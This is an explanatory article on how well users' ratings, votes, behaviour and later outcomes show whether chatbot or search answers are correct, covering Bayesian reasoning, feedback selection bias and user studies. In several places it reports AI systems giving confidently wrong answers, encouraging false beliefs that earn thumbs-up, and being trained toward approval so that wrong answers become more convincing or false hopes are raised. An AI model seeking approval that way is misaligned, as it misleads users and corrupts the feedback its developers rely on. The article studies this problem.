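# How far users' feedback can verify the correctness of an AI or knowledge system's answers

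## What a user's approval says about an answer's correctness

Chatbots, search engines and other systems that answer questions collect reactions from their users. A user can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choose between two answers, reply that something is wrong, or leave. Companies use these reactions to evaluate and improve their systems. The reactions are useful for checking accuracy only to the extent that users can tell right answers from wrong ones and react accordingly.

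Users often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of AI models, gives an example in an undated article criticizing Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena), a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly explained that they differ. The visitor voted for the first. The round pan has a base of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who trusted the winning answer could make nearly twice as much batter as the pan holds. Surge AI thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. That is a guess about the voter's motive, and the company has a commercial interest in discrediting free votes, but the pan sizes confirm that the answer was wrong. If a user had given the same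 answer a thumbs-up, the AI company collecting the feedback would have recorded it as a success.

### Correctness, usefulness and satisfaction

An answer is correct if it is true, or if it does what the user asked, by a standard independent of the user's opinion of it. Approval is the user's favourable verdict, such as a thumbs-up, an acceptance or a judgement that the answer is right. The definition of correctness includes doing what the user asked because much of what people ask has no true-or-false answer. A program that crashes, for example, is incorrect even though it asserts nothing false. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 conversations between people and chatbots and found factual claims in only 12 of the responses. Most of the rest concerned recommendations, feelings, or questions of politics and morals.

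Research on web search has long distinguished correctness from usefulness and satisfaction. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) describes usefulness as the user's own opinion of whether a result meets their need, whereas outside assessors usually judge relevance. It cites earlier work that found many highly relevant results that were of no use to the person searching. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, define satisfaction as the user's perceived fulfilment of an information need. According to *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (2025), satisfaction alone does not reliably predict usefulness, and it reflects how a whole task went more than how a single query did.

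All three coincide when the user needs a correct answer and learns whether it is correct before judging it. This happens when someone pastes a formula into a spreadsheet and sees a total they already knew, but not when someone asks about an unfamiliar point of history. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found that crowdworkers had trouble spotting factual flaws in answers, and that their satisfaction correlated strongly with their confidence that an answer was accurate. The paper suggests that fluent writing may also raise satisfaction, and current systems write fluently even when they are wrong.

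Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people wrote that they wanted from AI. Truthfulness was requested by 49%, more than twice the share for any other value. In the 50 conversations they checked, however, two users picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda, and an expert in Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. Much of the difference in how users responded came from what they already knew or thought they knew.

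### What each kind of feedback records

In its design guidance for AI products, Microsoft divides feedback into explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, and implicit feedback, which a system gathers from their actions. Ratings, choices and corrections are mostly explicit, and behaviour is implicit. Developers can learn about later outcomes through either kind.

| Kind of feedback | What it records directly | What it leaves open |
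|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs, stars, a heart) | The user's verdict at one moment | The reason for the verdict |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user preferred | Whether either answer is correct |
| Written correction | What the user thinks is wrong or wants changed | Whether the user is right |
| Behaviour (copying, clicking, asking again, leaving) | An action | What the user thought of the answer |
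| Later outcome | What happened after the user relied on the answer | How much the answer contributed |

A user's rating reflects much besides the quality of the answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, found that users often don't give a thumbs-up when a model asks a sensible clarifying question, and save it for the final concrete answer. They also tend to give one at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night.

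Side-by-side choices remove some of this noise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to Chatbot Arena see two anonymous answers and learn the models' names only after voting, so reputation cannot sway the vote. The buttons are A, B, tie and "both are bad". Without that last button, both answers could be wrong even when a visitor votes for A.

Written reactions give more detail, especially complaints, which tend to point to something in the answer, unlike a message such as "thanks, great". When annotators for *WildFeedback* (2024) sorted users' messages by type, dissatisfied messages were mostly about factual errors or a need for revision, while satisfied ones contained praise, thanks and remarks on progress.

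Data on users' behaviour is plentiful but hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues studied AI overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. In traditional search, a user who spends more than 30 seconds on a page has probably found it useful. When the page is listed below an AI overview, the same amount of time may mean that the overview failed and the user went looking elsewhere, or that it was good enough to make them curious. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that an answer was correct. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations the model marked as failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user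 accepts it.

Later outcomes come closest to measuring correctness, because they show what happened when the user acted on the answer. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of poisoning, as a result of trying to follow advice on cutting salt. A rating given on the day of the conversation could not have reflected that. *RLHS* (2025) raises the same problem for chatbots that advise customers. As far as its authors know, developers train these chatbots on customers' immediate satisfaction, before anyone learns whether the purchase was a good one.

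*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared thumbs-up rates across different kinds of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The rate was above average when the transcript showed users adopting false beliefs with the model's encouragement. It was well below average when users had gone against their own values by acting on what the model wrote, which they often said they regretted. The ratings cover whole conversations and the comparison is observational, so it can't show that discovering the harm changed anyone's rating. The pattern still fits the simple explanation that people mark down the mistakes they have noticed.

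### How far a verdict moves the probability

Three numbers determine how well a user's verdict indicates whether an answer is correct. Base accuracy, p, is the share of all the system's answers that are correct. The true approval rate, t, is the share of correct answers that users approve. The false approval rate, f, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that users approve. For now, we assume that every answer gets a verdict, although in practice most users give none.

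Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct (p = 0.7), and its users approve 90% of the correct answers (t = 0.9) and 60% of the wrong ones (f = 0.6). They approve 630 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so a thumbs-up raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to about 78% (630/810). They disapprove of 70 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so a thumbs-down lowers the probability to about 37% (70/190).

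The general rule is a case of Bayes' theorem. Answers that are both correct and approved make up a share pt of the total, and answers that are wrong but approved make up (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

P(correct | approved) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

and the same reasoning for disapproval gives

P(correct | disapproved) = p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

The rule is easier to see in odds. Before any feedback, the odds that an answer is correct are p to 1 − p, here 7 to 3. Approval multiplies these odds by t/f, which is 1.5, and disapproval multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is one quarter. A thumbs-down from these users is therefore much stronger evidence than a thumbs-up, because they rarely reject a correct answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb: "a thumbs-down usually means something went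 wrong".

However, how likely a rejected answer is to be wrong depends heavily on p. If the same users rate a system that is right 95% of the time, about 83% of the answers they reject will be correct. This share rises as the system becomes more accurate.

With base accuracy held at 70%, different users produce very different results:

| t | f | Share of all answers approved | Correct, if approved | Correct, if disapproved |
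|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 66% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 69% | 61% | 90% |

When t equals f, as in the third row, the ratio t/f is 1, and an approved answer is no more or less likely to be correct than one picked at random. The same row has the highest approval rate in the table, 90%. A flawless system whose users approve 90% of correct answers would have the same rate, so it cannot be distinguished by approval rate alone from a system that gets three answers in ten wrong.

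In the last row f exceeds t, so an approved answer is less likely to be correct than an unrated one. This can happen when the wrong answer is the one users expected or hoped for, as with the user who took accurate vaccine information for propaganda. *WildReward* (2026) also reports from chat logs that users often react badly when a model correctly declines a sensitive request, which lowers t. An analyst who knew that f exceeded t could still learn from the verdicts by treating approval as evidence against an answer and disapproval as evidence for it. Without that knowledge the analyst could be misled, because a thumbs-up looks the same in every row.

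In ordinary conversation, t is probably above f. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) had independent crowdworkers judge messages from a public chatbot. They rated messages that users had liked as good more often than other messages, and disliked ones much less often. But this compares the crowdworkers' opinions with the users' opinions. To estimate t and f, someone has to take an audit sample, a random set of answers, and establish which are correct from expert judgement, tests or records.

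One audit also won't permanently settle how well approval tracks correctness. *CharacterFlywheel* found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a rating may reflect the task more than the answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards for models have risen over time. If so, an unchanged model can lose approval without becoming less accurate.

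### Reward models, RLHF and the demand for users' feedback

A reward model is trained to predict people's verdicts, so that developers can use its scores in place of those verdicts when they train another model. For side-by-side choices, a standard method known as Bradley-Terry gives each answer a score and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Reward models can also be trained on reactions to single answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built one at Meta from a million chatbot responses, each labelled by whether the user had put a heart on it. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But even a perfect predictor of approval would on average score correct answers at t and wrong ones at f, the rates at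 which users approve of each, so it would reproduce any confusion users had between correct and wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. The model generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually mix several signals. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. As Sharma and colleagues note, developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, but human feedback remains central.

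That feedback has traditionally come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Developers also want users' verdicts, partly because users give them unpaid, in the course of their own work. These verdicts are plentiful even without feedback buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in the text of 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 454 of the first 1,000 in another. Users' verdicts also concern real questions. Han and colleagues argue convincingly that annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about.

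Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal because they were plentiful, easy to interpret and correlated with retention. A 10-point rise in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. They describe hearts as a proxy for satisfaction. Microsoft's guidance suggests user feedback as a metric for "output correctness", among other things, but feedback can't measure correctness without an estimate of t and f.

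Developers use users' verdicts to measure, calibrate and train systems. To measure a system, they work back from the approval rate to p. To calibrate it, they adjust its stated confidence to match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Training is the use most exposed to error, because it changes the answers that users see. Training can increase approval by making the model right more often, which raises p, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises f.

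## Which users leave feedback, and how to correct for the silence of the rest

Most answers never get a verdict from users, which makes it harder to calculate how well verdicts indicate correctness. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 messages that 372 Google developers sent to an in-house coding assistant. The developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of turns. At Meta, Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied a university English course where 1,899 students could like or dislike automated comments on their essays. The students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Only 259 of them rated anything, and the ten most active gave a median of 18.5 ratings.

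Whether users rate an answer depends partly on what rating they would give it, a pattern statisticians call "not missing at random". If the users who responded were a random sample, a low response rate would do little harm, because four hundred ratings would be enough to estimate the share of satisfied users to within about five percentage points.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) found direct evidence of this among users of Yahoo's internet radio service. When asked about their habits, 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then had users rate ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than among the ratings the same people had left on their own. When someone had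 rated the same song both ways, the two ratings mostly agreed, so people had not simply become harsher. Part of the gap came from which songs they heard, because users could steer the service towards music they liked.

Feedback can skew negative or positive. Nam and colleagues also had an AI model classify the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and found about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. A developer has to write again to improve on a bad answer but can get back to work after a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the same explanation for finding positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages. In the English course, however, 92% of the ratings were likes.

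### How 80% satisfaction becomes 29% positive ratings

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a chatbot one question, and 8,000 of them are satisfied with the answer. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Only 29% of its ratings are positive (80/280), although 80% of its users are satisfied.

The distortion depends on the ratio between the two response rates. Write q for the share of users who are satisfied, and κ (kappa) for how many times likelier dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied ones. Then

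thumbs-up / thumbs-down = (q / (1 − q)) × (1 / κ).

Here the true odds of satisfaction are 4 to 1 and κ is 10, so the odds among the ratings are 0.4 to 1.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. With ten million users, the positive share would still be 29%, and the company would only be more confident in the wrong number. Pollsters have had the same problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared surveys with official vaccination figures and found that very large ones overestimated uptake.

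Missing feedback distorts individual ratings less than it distorts the tally. If satisfaction alone determines whether users respond, correct and wrong answers lose the same fraction of their thumbs-up, so each thumbs-up received still multiplies the odds of correctness by t/f. The absence of a rating is very weak evidence. In the earlier example with p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, at the response rates above, it would raise the probability that an answer is correct only to about 71%.

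### Reweighting by topic

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), by Morandi and Viswanathan of the networking company Cisco, proposes a three-step correction for the tally.

First, software groups the conversations by topic by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and running a clustering algorithm on the lists. Next, a statistical model estimates how often users in each group respond and what share of them are satisfied. Where a group has few ratings, the model moves its estimate towards the average for all groups, so that a rare topic with only two ratings, both thumbs-down, isn't estimated at 0% satisfaction. Finally, the method averages the groups' satisfaction rates, weighting each group by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

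Suppose a chatbot handles 9,000 conversations about recipes, with 90% of users satisfied, and 1,000 about taxes, with 50% satisfied. Recipe users rate 1% of their conversations and tax users rate 10%. The company gets 90 ratings on recipes, 81 of them positive, and 100 on taxes, 50 of them positive. The raw positive share is 69%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, which matches the true satisfaction rate.

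The reweighted estimate is correct here because satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic were equally likely to respond. If dissatisfied cooks were more likely to respond than satisfied ones, reweighting would not remove that bias. Correcting it requires a separate response rate for each group, which can't be calculated from the ratings. Each topic has only two counts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but three unknowns: the satisfaction rate and the two response rates. All the combinations below would produce 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down from 10,000 conversations.

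| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.84% | 40% |

The counts show only that at least 80 users were satisfied and at least 200 were not. To choose between the rows, an analyst has to know something about how users respond. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore start their model with rough assumptions, or priors, that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The data can shift either estimate. The model makes no such assumption about how many users are satisfied.

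### A test with simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four model answers each, all scored by GPT-4. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. The clustering step produced 18 topics, and they dropped the answers it could not place, about 49% of the total. They then simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Satisfied users responded at rates between 2% and 12%, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

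| Maximum κ | Error of the raw positive share | Error after reweighting by topic only | Error with response-rate priors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 2.5 points | 0.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 13 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 26 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 33 points | 12.9 points |

The abstract gives the raw share's error as 25 to 43 points, but the low end in the detailed results is 2.5. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. When the two response rates were equal, it was less accurate than the raw share because the model corrected for a bias that did not exist. At a maximum κ of 10, the four versions of the model without outside information on response rates were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them, which used the same pair of response rates for every topic, overestimated satisfaction at 85%.

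In the main run at that setting, the corrected estimate was 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true rate in all 50 repeats of the simulation, but it was typically about 40 points wide. That is too imprecise for a company to notice a five-point drop in satisfaction.

The simulation's conditions also favored the method. The assumed 7% response rate is exactly the midpoint of the range from which the simulator drew its rates, and every simulated user voted honestly. A real company would have to estimate its own response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of users are satisfied, then calculating the response rates from the observed counts. For the company with 80 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down, this gives the second row of the earlier table, which corresponds to 50% satisfaction when the true figure is 80%. Any other pair of counts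 would also give 50%, because the shortcut assumes it. They argue that their priors are loose enough to absorb the error, but they make this argument for satisfaction rates between 30% and 70%, a range that excludes this company's 80%.

Measuring the response rates would be safer. A company could ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, much as the Yahoo researchers did with random songs, and compare the result with the ratings that users give unprompted. Morandi and Viswanathan themselves recommend checking the corrected estimate against a small set of answers that people have judged.

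Even a perfect correction would only estimate how many answers satisfy users, not how many are correct. In the same example, it would give the approval rate of 81%, although only 70% of the answers are correct. The simulation can't show this gap because it uses GPT-4's score as both the user's opinion and the truth. The English course offers some evidence of the gap. Experienced teachers gave the comments that students liked an average quality score of 4.12, those they disliked 3.83, and those they viewed without rating 4.04. The differences were not statistically significant, so the students' ratings were a poor guide to quality as the teachers judged it.

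### How the buttons affect what users report

Response rates also depend on how a product asks for feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with AI features, 32 of which collected feedback on those features. These 32 almost always invited negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Some accepted both kinds on the web but only negative feedback in their mobile version. Satisfied users of those mobile versions have no way to report their satisfaction, and reweighting the complaints cannot show how many such users there are.

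The researchers also asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. Participants readily used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to report an unhelpful answer. For problems they considered more serious, such as potential harm, some skipped these buttons and searched the menus for a way to file a report. A count of thumbs-down ratings can therefore miss some of the worst failures. Participants also disagreed about whether a thumbs rating applied to the answer just generated or to the whole feature.

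Forms that ask for a reason can also distort the results. In the products that Frik and colleagues inspected, the preset reasons always covered the quality of the answer, including its accuracy, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Frik and colleagues expect users to under-report problems that aren't listed. They also warn that users who think they must give a reason may close the form without even submitting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to their summary of *Constraining Participation* (2024), ChatGPT's feedback features encourage quick reactions to performance and discourage discussion among users.

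This evidence is qualitative. Frik and colleagues watched people use a mock-up and did not measure how changing the design affected the number of ratings. eBay funded the work and employs two of the authors. *Simple Surveys* (2019) reports a case from ordinary use, though only by the company's own account, in which Netflix's spokespeople credited a simpler rating system with a sharp increase in ratings, partly because it took less thought. Netflix also wanted the new system to flatten the distinction between "guilty pleasures" and "great films", so ratings from before and after the change don't mean quite the same thing.

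### When a comparison of two versions is safe

Companies often care less about the exact level of satisfaction than about whether a new version is better than the old one. Feedback can show this despite selection bias if κ is the same for both versions, because κ cancels out when the analyst divides one version's ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down by the other's. Suppose the new version satisfies 85% of users instead of 80%, with response rates still at 1% and 10%. The positive share rises from 29% to 36%, which exaggerates the improvement but still ranks the better version higher. The comparison also holds if the total number of ratings changes, as long as both response rates change in proportion.

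The comparison fails when κ differs between versions. Suppose the new version still satisfies 80% of users but ends its answers with a cheerful goodbye, which raises the response rate among satisfied users from 1% to 1.5%. The company gets 120 thumbs-up for every 200 thumbs-down, a positive share of 37.5%. This version scores higher than the one that satisfied 85%, even though it satisfies no more users than before. A redesigned button or a new feedback form can have the same effect.

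The best protection is to run both versions at the same time, with the same buttons, and assign users to them at random. The two groups then have similar habits and ask about similar things, so κ can differ only if the versions themselves affect who responds. This test still compares how satisfied users are rather than how often the answers are correct.

Comparisons over time are much riskier. In the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share of conversations about software development fell over the period, while the shares of several more personal subjects rose. The researchers could not tell whether the model's behaviour, its users, or only the mix of users who chose to rate had changed. Reweighting by topic can adjust for a shift in subject matter, but not for users who leave. The Google developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly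 less likely to use the assistant in the next. If the least satisfied users drop out, the average rating can rise without any improvement in the assistant.

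## When users can tell a correct answer from a wrong one

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would reflect correctness only where users could find out whether an answer was right. Users can run code and formulas, and they can look up recorded facts such as dates and dosages. If an answer leads to an action with a visible result, they can act on it and wait for the outcome. Users who already know the subject can judge fastest, but people mostly ask about things they don't know. Users who neither check an answer nor know the subject can only judge how it reads.

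### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, and discover the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even afterwards. Car repair is a typical example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that only needed adjusting, the car runs, and the driver can't tell that the cheaper job would have been enough.

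AI systems give answers of all three kinds.

| Answer | Kind of good | When the user can judge it | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fix | Mostly search | Before relying on it, by running it | Faults that the user's tests don't reach, such as a security hole |
| Restaurant tip | Experience | After the meal | Whether another restaurant would have been better |
| Diagnosis | Credence | Sometimes never | Whether the patient would have recovered anyway |
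| Legal opinion | Credence | If a dispute puts it to the test | Errors in all the cases that never reach a dispute |

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes generative AI as a new participant in credence goods markets, which include medical, legal and financial advice. Economists worry mainly about fraud in these markets, because the expert who makes the diagnosis often sells the treatment too. A chatbot usually has nothing to sell, but its users are no better able to notice its mistakes.

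The classification also depends on the user. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a treatment is necessary. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians and their families to have one of seven major operations. They add that customers notice when a repair does too little, because the problem persists, but not when it does too much. Feedback on AI systems probably also misses unnecessary work. A programmer will complain about a fix that leaves the bug in place, but may give a thumbs-up to one that needlessly rewrites a whole module.

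### Judging an answer by how it reads

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge answers on subjects they mostly don't know. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%, and the participants scored 59% to 60%, depending on the model. The models' internal probabilities, which chatbots don't normally display, scored 75% to 78%.

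When users either approve or disapprove of each answer, and ties count as half, this score equals (1 + t − f)/2, where t is the share of correct answers they approve and f is the share of wrong answers they approve. A score of 59% means that users approve correct answers only 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For example, if 70% of answers are correct, and users approve 80% of the correct ones and 62% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has only a 75% chance of being correct.

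The questions were harder than everyday ones. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. That 39% is below the models' overall accuracy of about 50%, so participants had some sense of where the model was weak, even though they usually couldn't supply the right answer.

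Readers who can't check the content are easily swayed by its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make several models write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers marked a subset themselves as an approximate standard. The crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

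A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same answers, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In another experiment in the same paper, a refusal to answer lowered overall ratings much more than a factual error did.

Longer explanations can also raise users' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they varied the explanations participants saw. Participants were better at telling them apart when a phrase such as "I am not sure" came with the answers in which the model's confidence was lowest. However, these phrases didn't make participants' own answers more accurate.

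A model's doubts about a claim can help only users who notice them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reply when a user repeats a false statement while asking for something else. In one scenario, a student preparing for an exam mentions the statement and asks for search terms on the topic. Across five languages and several versions of the request, the models disputed the false statement in 65% of their replies. They often did so indirectly, with phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", or mixed the objection with praise.

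The researchers then showed replies to 300 English-, German- and Chinese-speaking crowdworkers. Each participant read five replies of one randomly assigned type: an explicit refutation, an indirect objection, an affirmation followed by an indirect objection, or an affirmation alone. Participants rated the accuracy of each false statement on a five-point scale before and after reading the reply. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers presented it as an evaluation of the models' suggestions and asked participants to list three search terms they would use.

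After an explicit refutation, only 47% of the English speakers' ratings and 44% of the German speakers' ratings marked the false statement as inaccurate. After an indirect objection, 29% did in both groups. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and two or three of those contained the objection.

In English and German, only explicit refutation reliably shifted people's beliefs in the right direction. Among Chinese speakers, only an affirmation followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect, so the best wording may vary between groups of readers. Students facing a real exam might also read differently from paid crowdworkers.

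Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlooked errors by the models, whereas these readers overlooked the models' corrections of someone else's error. A student could give such a reply a thumbs-up for its search terms and go on believing the false statement. The company would still be correct to count the thumbs-up as approval of a correct answer.

### Looking it up

In theory, citations let users check an answer without knowing the subject. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four search engines that wrote answers with links to web pages. Annotators found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

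| Search engine | Citations that supported their sentence | Perceived helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Engines with less accurate citations tended to seem more helpful. The correlation is −0.96, but it is based on only four engines and weakens to about −0.78 without Bing Chat.

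The annotators also had good reason to mark down some well-cited answers. Bing Chat copied its sources most closely, even when they didn't address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated passages about biological evolution. A citation can support a false sentence if the source is wrong, so Liu and colleagues stress that they measured whether users could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true.

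Checking also takes time. The trained annotators needed about four minutes for each answer with citations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users would make the effort. They gave 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, and showed them a fictional AI system's response to each question. Half of the responses were wrong. The responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the material in 2024 with ChatGPT and Perplexity. All the sources were real and relevant to the question, even when the answer was wrong.

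| What accompanied the answer | Accepted when correct (t) | Accepted when wrong (f) | Correct, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 46% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 49% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 52% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 51% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because half of the answers were correct. In every condition, about half of the accepted answers were correct. Without sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible than they would in ordinary use. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

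Most participants (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source. When participants did click, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 76% when they had sources but didn't click. They also accepted more of the correct answers (82% against 75%) and spent about twice as long on the question. Participants chose when to click, so some of these differences may reflect who clicked and on which questions.

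Some answers contained enough information for readers to spot the error without clicking. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. Participants still accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations like this, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations.

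### Running the answer

Programmers can test an answer directly, but they can still misjudge it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers had 20 minutes to judge answers to real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. ChatGPT had written some of the answers and people had written the rest. Participants could run code and search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow. All of them tested at least part of one answer, yet they failed to recognize ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time.

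Running the code reveals only some errors. The researchers also examined 517 ChatGPT answers and found mistakes in 52% of them. The most common mistakes were conceptual, where ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, so the code could run perfectly but solve a different problem. Seven of the 12 participants said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, though with so few participants the study could easily have missed one.

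Models have become much more accurate since 2023, so the 52% is out of date. The 39% depends on the programmers as well as the model, so a better model won't necessarily reduce it. If newer models avoid the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to spot. The later experiments by Kim and colleagues and in *Pushback in a Haystack* used newer models, and participants still missed a great deal. The tasks differ too much to show whether people have become better or worse at checking.

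### Waiting for the outcome

*RLHS* tested whether people give more accurate ratings after seeing the consequences of advice. When customers rate a shopping chatbot right after the conversation, they have to predict how satisfied they will be with the purchase, and the chatbot's claims influence that prediction. In the paper's method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, which a rater sees before judging the advice. The simulator can work out the result without seeing the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

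A language model also acted as the rater during training, so the evidence about people comes from a separate experiment with 200 participants. Each participant used one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings, to shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants couldn't see the relevant specifications themselves. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

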